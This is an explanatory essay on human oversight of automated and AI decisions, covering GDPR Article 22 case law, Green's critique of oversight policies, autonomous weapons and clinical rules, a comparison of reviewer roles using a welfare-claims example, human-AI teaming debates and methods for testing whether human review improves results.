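European law, by contrast, restricts some automated decisions. France restricted automated profiling in court and administrative decisions in 1978, and a European directive of 1995 required member states to create a right against certain fully automated decisions. Neither had much effect. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, replaced the directive's provision in 2018, and violations can lead to large fines.

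Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job application counts as such a decision, but showing someone an advertisement usually does not. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result.

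The word "solely" gives companies an obvious way to avoid Article 22. The article applies if the retailer's hiring tool rejects everyone who scores below 60, but if a recruiter clicks "confirm" on each rejection, the retailer can claim that a person decided. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole with guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Guidance does not bind courts, and two judgments in 2023 did more to narrow the loophole.

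One case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA could say that it decided nothing, the bank could say that a person had decided, and the borrower would have no protection from either. By contrast, according to Huq, the only earlier decision that seems to have touched on the 1995 version of the right was a German one, which held that the right did not cover credit scoring.

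For a recruiter, the ruling shifts attention from whether she signed the rejection to how much the score determined it. It doesn't specify how much influence is too much. A retailer whose recruiters followed the score 99 times in 100 would be in legal difficulty, but that figure could also mean that the tool was good and the recruiters agreed with it after reading each file.

The other judgment concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said employees in a specialist team had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that these employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated. After this ruling, a company that relies on human review has to be ready to prove what its reviewers did.

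The largest penalty came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, attributes the violation to a "complete absence of human intervention". The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber is appealing and says that people are now involved in these decisions, according to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026). Because the regulator found no human review at all, the fine doesn't show how much review would have been enough, but it does show that a regulator can hold a company to account without a human reviewer to blame. The fine came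 six years after the drivers complained, too late to be much help to anyone who needed the income in 2020.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would recast the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and let companies rely on those conditions even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member state governments seem to have had doubts too, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the changes to Article 22 appeared to have been dropped from an early compromise text in the Council, where those governments negotiate. The Council settled its position on 21 October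 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported the next day that talks with the Parliament and the Commission were still to come. The reform has not become law, so the 2016 wording still applies.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, reviews the purposes proposed for this right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". Unlike Huq, he wants more ways for people to take part, including before the system runs, after it decides and above the level of single decisions. For example, a works council could negotiate the cut-off of 60 before the system runs, which might do more for applicants than a recruiter who sees only their scores.

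### Green's survey of 41 policies

Article 22 became a model for much of the world. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), collected 41 documents on how people should oversee government algorithms: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 manuals, policies and court rulings about risk-assessment tools in American courts and child welfare.

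Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the GDPR does. Kenya and Argentina adopted or proposed default bans on such decisions, while Brazil and Uganda allow them but give the people affected protections, often including a right to ask for a human afterwards. Another 14 documents stress human discretion. For example, the developer of one pretrial tool emphasised that judges are "not required" to follow it. The remaining 7, among them the first draft of the EU AI Act, call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the 7 defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that the reviewer must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh other relevant information.

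Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies require of them. Rules against "solely" automated decisions are easy to satisfy by having a person approve the output without scrutiny, and they do not cover most of the controversial tools, because a person already makes the final decision. Letting people override an algorithm does not fix its bad advice, because they are poor at telling when it is wrong. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges override risk scores, but often to detain people whom the tool recommends releasing, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

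In his account, the measures meant to make review "meaningful" work little better. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust the output more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Even people who don't simply defer to a risk score unknowingly start to give risk more weight than the other factors they are supposed to consider.

Green acknowledges some evidence that human oversight can work. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's advice can also help. Oversight may therefore work in some cases, but his survey of the evidence shows that a legislator can't assume it will.

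Green's second objection is that requiring human oversight makes people comfortable with systems that nobody should be using, and this would hold even if reviewers became much better. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, might be biased and might violate a defendant's right to due process. It still allowed judges to use the scores if they exercised discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to show judges a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court's worries about bias still stand.

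Officials can also change how they describe a system when it is criticized. Austria's employment service praised an algorithm that sorts job seekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" for staff when critics complained. Some uses would be unjust even if a person carefully checked every result. Green includes police facial recognition among them, because a more accurate version would make surveillance more effective.

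A plan in Nevada has both problems. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes an AI tool that would read the transcripts and evidence in disputed unemployment claims and draft a ruling, cutting the time from three hours to five minutes. A human referee who agrees with the draft would sign it. A referee who disagrees would have to rewrite it, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. The referee keeps full legal authority, but disagreeing takes more work than signing and invites questions. Nobody could read a three-hour case in five minutes, so the referee would mostly be judging whether the draft sounds right.

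### Making the agency prove its case

Green would require any agency that wants to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions to first publish a written justification and get approval from the public or an elected body.

The justification starts with uses that are unacceptable at any level of accuracy, which the law should ban. For other uses, the agency has to consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the system is. A system counts as trustworthy if tests on the actual task show accurate and fair results and outsiders can inspect its code and training data. The standard of proof rises with the stakes. Green combines the two considerations as follows.

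| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **System is not trustworthy** | People decide. AI helps only if rigorous research shows a benefit. | People decide without AI. |
| **System is trustworthy** | The system decides, alone or nearly so. | People decide. AI helps only if rigorous research shows a benefit. |

Unlike most of the policies in Green's survey, the table never uses human review to make up for an untrustworthy system. It also leaves decisions to the machine where too much human involvement could make them worse.

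If the agency wants people to work with the system, it must test the two together. Green suggests starting with cheap online experiments on members of the public, then testing the officials who will use the system, and monitoring those officials after it goes live. None of the 41 policies required such a test before deployment. For the approval stage, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must get the council's consent at a public meeting before they use surveillance technology. National agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and respond to them, as American regulators do when they make rules.

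Green does not estimate what this would cost, but the testing alone could be expensive. Suppose a welfare office expects the system to reduce wrong decisions from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. An experiment with a good chance of detecting that difference needs about 3,200 decisions made with the system and 3,200 without it. At twenty minutes each, these would take more than 2,000 hours, or over a year's work for one person. The office would also need to know the right answer in every case, and it might have to repeat the experiment when the vendor replaces the model. A national agency could afford this, but a small town could do so only if towns shared results or the vendor paid for independent tests.

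Delay can also do harm. Under Green's default, people keep deciding until the agency proves its case, but nobody makes the existing human process pass the same test. If officials wrongly refuse 10 per cent of claims and a ready system would wrongly refuse 5 per cent, each month of review adds wrongful refusals equal to 5 per cent of that month's claims. *A Right to a Better Decision*, an essay in The Regulatory Review on Huq's article, draws from it the principle that people should have a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. On that principle, the agency should publish its current staff's error rate next to the system's. Green partly anticipates this point when he notes that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping things as they are.

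Public approval is the less convincing half of the remedy. It gives people a say over surveillance or policing, and no accuracy test can replace that. But pressure from residents also led Flint to drop a tool that worked, and an elected council may be no better than a court at judging an algorithm. The retailer has no electorate to consult, although it could consult its staff or a regulator. A sensible version would require evidence for every high-stakes use, and a public vote only for uses that people might reasonably reject even if they worked perfectly.

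### The use of force

Some decisions seem to belong to people regardless of error rates, and killing is the clearest example. Nobody can appeal against it afterwards. It also requires moral judgments that Huq thinks machines should not make, such as whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive. He adds that removing people makes each strike cheaper, so keeping a human in the loop might restrain the growth of lethal drone use. He thinks this could justify a duty to keep one if it did not seriously harm the war effort.

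US policy does not go that far. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in the version issued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. It allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before use in the field. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including supervised ones that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. In the terms defined earlier, a commander who chooses the area, time and type of target may be over the loop even though no person is in the loop.

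Many governments and campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which sounds stricter. Green notes that it has wide support but that nobody agrees on what it entails. It could mean that a person approves each strike, or that a person understands the weapon and sets tight limits on where it operates, so countries that would never accept the same rule can all accept the phrase.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The treaty's expert group had to draft elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. In the General Assembly, where no country has a veto, 166 countries voted in December 2024 for further consultations and 3 voted against.

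The United States and China have put little in writing. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. China's account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Two years earlier, the White House had published a specific commitment, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Without a text that defines "involved", the word might mean that an officer approves each strike or that a minister approved the weapon years before.

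### Clinical decisions

One of California's 2026 workplace laws requires licensed healthcare workers to remain the decision-makers in clinical settings, as Merchant (2026) reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*. Since 2025, the state has also required health insurers to have a licensed professional, not software alone, decide whether to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary.

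The argument for having a person decide is stronger in patient care than in many offices. A nurse can examine the patient, ask questions and notice that he looks worse than his readings suggest, so she has evidence that the system may lack. Patients also want different things from treatment, and prediction can't settle the choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one. Because she is licensed, the nurse also has training, professional duties and something to lose if she is careless.

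Making a nurse the decision-maker does not ensure that she decides well. If a hospital gives her software that recommends a dose and forty patients to look after, she may accept every recommendation and still legally be the decision-maker. She also needs protection if she refuses a recommendation. According to Merchant, in the week that California's governor signed the law making nurses the decision-makers, he vetoed a bill that would have protected nurses who challenge unsafe uses of AI in hospitals.

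A reservation this broad can also cover decisions that should be automatic. An insulin pump that adjusts its own dose every few minutes would be useless if a nurse had to approve each change. The clinician decides to prescribe the pump and sets its limits, which puts her over the loop. A drafter should therefore name the decisions that a clinician must make in each case, such as diagnosis, discharge or withdrawal of treatment, and let her delegate the adjustments that follow from them.

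### Sorting a proposed use

A deployer can work through the following questions in order and stop at the first that settles the matter.

1. Would the use be wrong even if the system never made a mistake? If so, don't use it. A reviewer would only make it look respectable.
2. Does the law reserve the decision to a person? If so, a person must make it, and the deployer's remaining choice is whether AI may help.
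3. Is there something definite to predict or check, and do the available data measure it? If not, keep AI out of the decision.
4. Does the decision require moral judgment, or attention to circumstances that nobody could list in advance? If so, a person should decide, with AI supplying information only where tests show that it helps.
5. On this task, does the system do at least as well as the people who now decide, including for the groups it is most likely to treat unfairly? If not, improve it or leave it out.
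6. Would a reviewer have evidence that the system lacks, and time to use it? If so, require her approval before the decision takes effect, especially if the harm would be hard to undo. If not, let the system decide, audit the results and give people a quick way to dispute the facts.

The answers differ between the tasks the retailer's hiring tool performs. Checking whether a driver has the required licence reaches the last question and can run without a recruiter, as long as applicants can get a misreading of their licence corrected. In the EU, the retailer would also need one of Article 22's exceptions before rejecting anyone this way. Scoring applicants from 0 to 100 on expected job performance probably fails the third question, because the retailer has no record of how rejected applicants would have performed.

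## Choosing whether the person approves, monitors or works alongside the AI

A deployer that has decided to involve a person still has to choose that person's role. For example, a part-time cleaner claims help with her rent from a welfare office. Her employer pays her every four weeks, and this month she was paid twice. The office's AI system adds both wages together, calculates that she earned too much and proposes refusing her claim. The dates on the payslips in her file reveal the mistake.

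Suppose the office receives 10,000 claims a month and this fault affects 50 of them. The table sets out six roles the office could give an assessor. The hours are illustrative and assume that she needs 20 minutes to decide a claim from the documents, 3 minutes to approve a proposed decision and 12 minutes for a claim she shares with the system.

| Role | What the assessor does | Staff hours a month | If she does nothing |
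|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding with advice | Decides every claim, with the system's recommendation in view | 3,300 | Nobody gets a decision |
| Approving | Confirms or rejects each proposed decision | 500 | Nobody gets a decision |
| Monitoring | Watches decisions go out and can stop them | 160 | The refusal takes effect |
| Handling referrals | Decides the 1,000 claims that the system passes to her | 330 | Referred claims wait and the rest take effect |
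| Reviewing samples | Rechecks 400 finished claims | 130 | The refusal stands |
| Teaming | Shares each claim with the system | 2,000 | Her part of the claim waits |

### What each role can catch

An assessor who decides the claim herself has a good chance of noticing the dates, because she reads the payslips anyway. She can also catch a wrongful award, or telephone the cleaner about something missing from the file. But the office saves little by using the system, and she may gradually come to defer to its recommendation. If she sees "refuse" first and then looks for a reason, she can find one in the inflated earnings figure.

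Approving costs less than a sixth as much, mainly because she no longer reads the documents that contain the evidence. In three minutes she can catch a mistake that is obvious on the screen, such as a monthly rent of £60,000, but an income figure that wrongly adds two wages together looks normal. People in this role tend to start approving without checking, and every claimant has to wait for approval even when the system is right.

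A monitor would see about one decision a minute. She could notice that refusals had doubled since Monday and halt the system, but she would almost certainly miss the cleaner. Monitors also fail when the warning comes too late. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe how a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without needing its operator, who was looking down in the last seconds. Its first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact. A welfare office can give its monitor time to look by holding every refusal for a day.

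Referral makes the best use of the assessor's time if the system can identify the hard claims. It would not refer the cleaner's claim, because the sum is simple and nothing looks doubtful. The office could instead refer every refusal. An assessor would then read the cleaner's payslips, but nobody would examine wrongful awards. If the office refuses a fifth of claims, referring every refusal would mean 2,000 referrals and about 670 hours of assessors' time. Too many false alarms can also undermine referral. At the Melbourne Cricket Ground in April 2025, AI scanners picked out spectators for staff to search by hand, and two men allegedly still got in with firearms. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the staff may have grown tired and lost faith in the scanner after searching so many harmless people.

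Sampling is the cheapest role and helps the individual least. The cleaner's claim has a 4 per cent chance of being sampled, and the review comes after she has been refused. But the sample has about an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of the 50 affected claims, and an assessor who recognises the fault can have it fixed for everybody. Rarer faults are more likely to be missed, and if only 5 claims were affected, the chance would fall to about 18 per cent. The work is also wasted if the people who review samples have no authority to change the system.

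In a team, the system might flag two payments because it cannot determine whether they cover the same period. The assessor phones the employer, the system recalculates, and together they look for other claimants with four-weekly pay. They could catch errors that either would miss alone, but they need training, suitable software and time to coordinate. Teams typically fail when the assessor relies on the system to check the dates and the system is set up to leave that check to the assessor.

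Offices can combine these roles. In 800 hours a month, this office could have an assessor decide every refusal from the documents and recheck 400 other claims. That takes 300 hours more than having someone click through all 10,000 claims, but it looks like a much better use of staff time.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify roles by what would happen without the person. They compare a person in the loop to a gate, because nothing passes without her, and a person on the loop to a switch, because the process runs unless she changes it. On the ten-level scale of automation, the move from in the loop to on the loop is just one more step, from level 5 to level 6, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind. A regulator can tell which arrangement an office has by asking whether refusals still go out when the assessor is off sick.

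People can correct a process live, afterwards or in advance. A monitor who stops the cleaner's refusal corrects it live. A reviewer who finds it in last week's records corrects only the system's later behaviour. Someone can also correct the process in advance, for instance by barring the system from refusing anyone paid every four weeks, and revise that limit after seeing the results. Baum and Laux expect correction in advance to matter most for AI agents, which may act too fast for anyone to correct them live.

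They argue that a corrector can protect people better than a required approver. Requiring approval guarantees that a person was present, but not that she read the claim. An approver is also part of the process she is supposed to check, so if her manager counts the claims she clears, every claim she stops makes her look slow. They reserve the term "human overseer" for a corrector who substantially reduces the risk because the organisation has systematically prepared her and she is in a position to watch consciously and intervene.

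This compares a well-prepared corrector with a badly prepared approver, so it does not show that switches are better than gates. An approver with the same training, time and authority has one clear advantage, because a refusal waits for her if she is absent or distracted. Baum and Laux also acknowledge that a corrector's job may be harder, because she must stay vigilant without being engaged in the work. Their argument does refute the assumption that a law gives more protection merely by requiring approval. A gate makes sense where a wrong decision would do more harm than a late one and the deployer can afford careful approvers. With 10,000 claims a month, spending the same money on a few people with time to investigate may give more protection.

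Sometimes the only person who could oversee the system is the one who already approves its decisions. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent reviewer who looks at patterns across many claims, and software that shows the approver where her decisions differ from an independent benchmark.

They also ask whether the person could have reached the same judgment without the system. An assessor could have done so by reading the payslips, but not by seeing only the system's earnings total. People can lose this independence over time. They describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that her sense of which patients are in danger has come to match its warnings. She may still override it, but she is less likely to notice the kind of patient it misses.

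### How many questions the system asks

Chiodo and colleagues classify the same arrangements using the oracle machine, an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, query an outside source and continue with the answer. In their model, the source is a person. A query counts as "real" only if different answers could lead to different outputs, and the power to stop the program does not count.

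They distinguish three set-ups. Write x for the claim file, g for the program's work and h for the person's answer.

- **Trivial monitoring:** the program asks no real questions. Its output is g(x), whoever is watching, unless the person stops it and there is no output.
- **Endpoint action:** the program asks one real question at the end, and the answer is the output, h(g(x)).
- **Involved interaction:** the program asks several real questions, with no limit fixed in advance. It works out a question from x, uses the answer to form the next question, and continues until it can produce an output.

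The formula for endpoint action shows why a final decision-maker may be helpless. If g reduces the cleaner's file to an earnings total, the assessor cannot distinguish between claimants with the same total, and she cannot recover the dates however skilled she is at h. She has to see part of x, or the program has to ask her about the paydays before it adds up the wages.

The classification also does not correspond to the distinction between gates and switches. An assessor who must approve each refusal is a gate. But if rejecting the refusal only halts the claim, Chiodo and colleagues would call her a trivial monitor. She takes endpoint action only if she can turn the refusal into an award. A legal duty of approval should therefore specify what happens when the person withholds approval.

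They want the law to require at least endpoint action in high-stakes uses, and ideally involved interaction, because a person who contributes at several points can add more knowledge and notice problems earlier. They admit that a vendor could fake involved interaction by asking questions the machine could answer itself, or by ignoring the person's answers. A buyer could check whether the system ignores the answers by changing the assessor's answers in some trial claims and seeing whether the decisions change.

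The more involved the person is, the harder it is to establish responsibility afterwards. If the assessor makes a single final decision, an investigator can see what she received and what she did with it. Over thirty exchanges, each answer influences the next question and each question influences how she sees the claim, so even a full log may not show which contribution caused the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which may be too strong. An investigator could sometimes rerun the program with one answer changed, but could not know how the assessor would have answered the later questions.

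It can also be easy to trace a failure to someone who was not to blame for it. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame in Paris in 2019, the cathedral's non-AI alarm sent the monitoring office a message that did not give the exact location. The employee on duty was on his third day and working alone. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and more than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. Chiodo and colleagues do not want courts to hold such people solely liable unless they acted maliciously or with serious negligence. They point to British asbestos cases as a possible model. In those cases, judges divided damages among employers according to how long each had exposed the worker.

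### What a team has to share

In *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) set out what people need in order to work together and then asked whether machines could provide it.

Team members need a shared goal and an agreement, usually unspoken, to put it ahead of their own convenience. Klein and colleagues call this agreement the Basic Compact. It obliges each member to correct misunderstandings and to warn the others before dropping out. A benefits system that cannot read a scanned payslip would have to report the problem instead of guessing the figure.

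The person and the AI also have to be able to predict each other. Designers must weigh this against the benefits of adaptation, because a system that adapts to its user becomes harder for her to predict. For example, the assessor may have learned to check four-weekly pay herself, and then the system starts adjusting for it too.

Roles must be adjustable so that each team member can redirect the others when conditions change. A supervisor who hears about the payday fault should be able to take all such claims away from the system within an hour, without waiting for the vendor to rewrite the software.

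Finally, they need a shared understanding of the situation and of what the others know. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The commander telephoned one of his staff to make sure he had seen it, because the display did not show who had noticed the event. Similarly, a flight crew may not know that the autopilot is compensating for ice on a wing unless it alerts them.

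This coordination takes effort, and Klein and colleagues list limiting that effort as one of their ten challenges. If coordinating takes the assessor longer than reading the payslips, she should work alone. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, offer a shorter test that suits a buyer better. Users must be able to see what the system is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily.

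In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter into such an agreement, though they imagined that future machines might join a team as a young child or a novice does. Language models have since removed part of the obstacle, because an assessor can now discuss a claim with one in ordinary words. But a system that converses fluently can still be unpredictable, and its fluency may make it seem more predictable than it is.

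The National Academies committee on human-AI teaming took up the idea for military use. It rejected the assumption that a team will automatically do better than a person or an AI system alone. In its judgment, people must be able to understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from what it tells them, and control it in time. It also noted general agreement that a person should be in charge, partly because people are legally and morally responsible and partly because they work better when they are engaged. To help with trust, the committee proposed measuring a system's "over-promise rate":

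over-promise rate = situations in which the system falls short of what users expect ÷ all relevant situations in which they use it

A vendor can lower this rate by improving the system or by claiming less for it. If the welfare office told its assessors that the system could not handle irregular paydays, they would know when to check its output. But the committee also found that nobody had a model that could predict how much each feature of a team contributes to its results, so a buyer cannot yet calculate whether better communication would be worth its price.

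### Whether AI is a teammate at all

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks designers should treat AI systems as powerful tools and remotely operated devices rather than teammates. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that a system can be highly automated and still give people a high level of control.

Shneiderman gives his reasons in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his later book. Computers cannot bear legal or moral responsibility, and calling them partners obscures who is responsible. It also leads designers to imitate people when a computer could do something better. One team built a rescue robot that described its camera's view in sentences, although the operator would have learned more, and faster, from the video. He prefers devices like the da Vinci surgical robot, which lets a surgeon make precise movements inside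 the body while she stays in control of the operation. By the same reasoning, the benefits system should show the cleaner's paydays on a calendar instead of discussing them in a chat.

The National Academies committee replied that soldiers have long worked with animals, and that nobody expects a search dog to do a human's job or have a human's authority. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) reports a similar complaint from Shneiderman's critics, who say he confuses a teammate of humans with a human-like teammate.

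Much of this dispute is about whether to call AI a tool or a colleague, and both sides want a person in charge. Shneiderman's design advice is sound under either name, and a deployer would be wise not to introduce software to its staff as a colleague. But "tool" can also mislead. A surgical robot stays still when the surgeon lets go, whereas a benefits system may keep refusing claims while the assessor is away. Whatever the software is called, once it acts by itself, someone has to establish the predictability and shared understanding that Klein and colleagues describe.

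Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, argue that teaming is a better basis for controlling modern AI than supervision. A supervisor plans a task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. They think this works poorly for foundation models, which are large models trained on vast amounts of data that can do many different tasks. In their view, these models work too fast for a supervisor to follow, cannot reliably detect when a task is beyond their abilities, and vary so much in their output that she may not know what abnormal behaviour looks like. They also describe supervision as negative control, in which a person steps in when something goes wrong, while teaming gives her positive control because she shapes the work throughout.

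Their requirements for a team resemble those of Klein and colleagues, with two useful additions. Members should be able to commit to a course of action, so that any departure from it stands out as a possible malfunction or attack. They should also develop conventions by working together repeatedly.

The criticism of supervision is stronger than the case for teaming. If a model is too opaque to supervise, it is also hard for a person to develop a shared understanding of the situation with it, and Tsamados and colleagues concede that this may be the hardest requirement to meet. They cite a review of 76 experiments on human-machine teams, most of them short laboratory simulations, and note that researchers lack clear measures of whether a team acts lawfully. Teaming seems most promising where the person can contribute at several points, as the assessor does when she can telephone employers.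 Even then, the office should have someone outside the team recheck a sample of the team's work, since an assessor who works closely with the system may come to miss the same things it does.

### Steering developers towards AI that needs workers

A deployer can choose only among the systems that developers build. Several economists argue that developers build too many systems designed to replace workers and too few designed to help them.

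Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, distinguish automation tools, such as dishwashers, from collaboration tools, such as stethoscopes, which are useful only to someone with the right expertise. They argue that a tool built to automate a task usually makes a poor collaboration tool if the automation fails. For example, an AI system built to read scans as a radiologist does can leave the doctor to choose between its answer and her own, with no way to discuss the difference. Aviation uses both kinds of tool. An automatic landing system flies the aircraft and may hand control back suddenly, whereas a head-up display projects flight data into the pilot's line of sight while she flies. Autor and Manyika say, without giving figures, that airlines have found fewer tail strikes and burst tyres when pilots land using the display than when the automatic system lands the aircraft.

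They accept that some systems, such as lifts, should run without human collaboration. Their case for collaboration applies where automation is still unreliable or human expertise is needed as a safeguard, so it weakens for each task that AI learns to do reliably. For example, an office that buys a collaborative system for checking payslips may have good reason to automate that check a year later.

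*The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) is more concerned with power. Employers still need workers when a machine extends what they can do, so the workers can insist on a share of the gains. If the machine imitates them instead, they lose that bargaining position and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. The trap in the title is that they may then be unable to change their situation. Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation wastes opportunities. Automating every job in ancient Greece would have given the Greeks plenty of leisure and clay pots, but no modern medicine.

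Brynjolfsson blames researchers, managers and governments for favouring technology that replaces workers. In the United States in 2021, the top federal tax rate was 37 per cent on income from work and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. A company that made a $1 billion profit with a thousand employees would therefore generate far more tax than one that made the same profit with none. Brynjolfsson would tax work and capital more equally and support training. He would not have officials decide which technologies help workers, because most technologies both help and replace them, and the result depends on how people use them.

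Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, blame misaligned incentives, the tendency of industries to stay on the path they started on, and an ideology that favours automation. They propose nine policies. Governments would invest in AI for health care and education, build up their own AI expertise, and fund research grants and prizes for collaborative systems. They would also tax labour and machines more equally, enforce competition law, give workers a say, protect workers' expertise as intellectual property, and remove occupational licensing barriers.

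Acemoglu and colleagues define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable. The economist Joshua Gans writes in *wtf is pro worker ai* that he still does not know what the term means after reading their paper. It is hard to apply in the welfare office, where a system that lets a trainee decide complicated claims makes her more valuable but makes a colleague's twenty years of experience less scarce. A subsidy for pro-worker AI would need a rule for such cases, whereas a change in tax rates would not.

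### When a required role mainly protects a job

One objection to laws that require human roles is that they preserve jobs without improving decisions. Suppose a law requires an assessor at the welfare office to approve every claim. This guarantees 500 hours of work a month, or about three full-time jobs. If the assessors catch only 5 of the 50 payday errors, and nothing else, the office spends 100 hours for each error caught. Rechecking a sample would take 130 hours and probably uncover the fault, so the office could correct all 50 claims and prevent the next month's errors. The approval rule is better for the assessors but worse for the cleaner, who also waits longer for her money.

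The roles required by California's workplace laws may be useful even though unions sought those laws. Workers may want a person in charge because they have seen the software fail. Keeping assessors employed also preserves knowledge the office will need when the system breaks down, as long as they use it in their work.

Protecting jobs is a legitimate aim in itself, but requiring human approval is a poor way to pursue it. Brynjolfsson argues that workers have bargaining power because production depends on what they know. An assessor who clicks through 10,000 claims is indispensable only because the law requires her approval, and she loses her position if a later legislature repeals that requirement. Licensing can also set groups of workers against each other. A rule that reserves a task for doctors protects them from software, but it also stops a nurse from doing the task with the software's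 help, even if she would do it well.

Legislators can treat protecting assessors' incomes and reducing wrongful refusals as separate aims. They can protect incomes by requiring notice, retraining or severance pay, and argue openly about the cost. To reduce wrongful refusals, they can require the office to show that its assessors make them less common, and let it move those assessors to whichever role lets them catch the most.

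## Testing whether the person improves the result

A welfare office that wants to show that its assessors reduce wrongful refusals has to find out what would have happened without them. It needs to know the right answer for a sample of claims, then compare how often the assessors alone, the AI system alone, and the two together reach it. Counting the refusals that assessors overturn is not enough, because some of those refusals were correct.

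### The person, the AI and both

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes two gains that people often confuse. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone, while synergy means that the combination does better than either one alone.

augmentation = result of person with AI − result of person alone

synergy = result of person with AI − result of person alone or AI alone, whichever is better

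A test therefore needs three arms: the person alone, the AI alone, and both together. If the office leaves out the AI-only arm, it learns whether the system helps its assessors but not whether the assessors improve the system's results. It can't tell whether the system was worth buying unless it also tests the assessors alone. A vendor has good reason to quote only augmentation, which can be large even when the person makes the system's results worse.

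Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right 55 per cent of the time alone, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer were right 69 per cent of the time. Augmentation, the gain over the person alone, was 14 points, but synergy, the gain over the better of the two alone, was minus 4. The researchers who ran it used the same set-up with photographs of birds and an AI that was again right 73 per cent of the time. People scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

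Which gain matters depends on which alternatives are available. If the law already reserves a decision for a person, the deployer can't use the AI alone, so augmentation is the right measure. A legislator still deciding whether to reserve the decision should look at synergy, because the new law would forbid using the AI alone.

The welfare office could take 1,000 past claims and have two experienced assessors decide each one from the documents without time pressure, with a third to settle disagreements. Their answers become the standard. Other assessors, who have not seen the claims, then decide some of them alone and some with the system, at their normal speed. To test the system alone, the office only has to record its proposals before anyone looks at them. The office can do this even where it could not lawfully act on the proposals.

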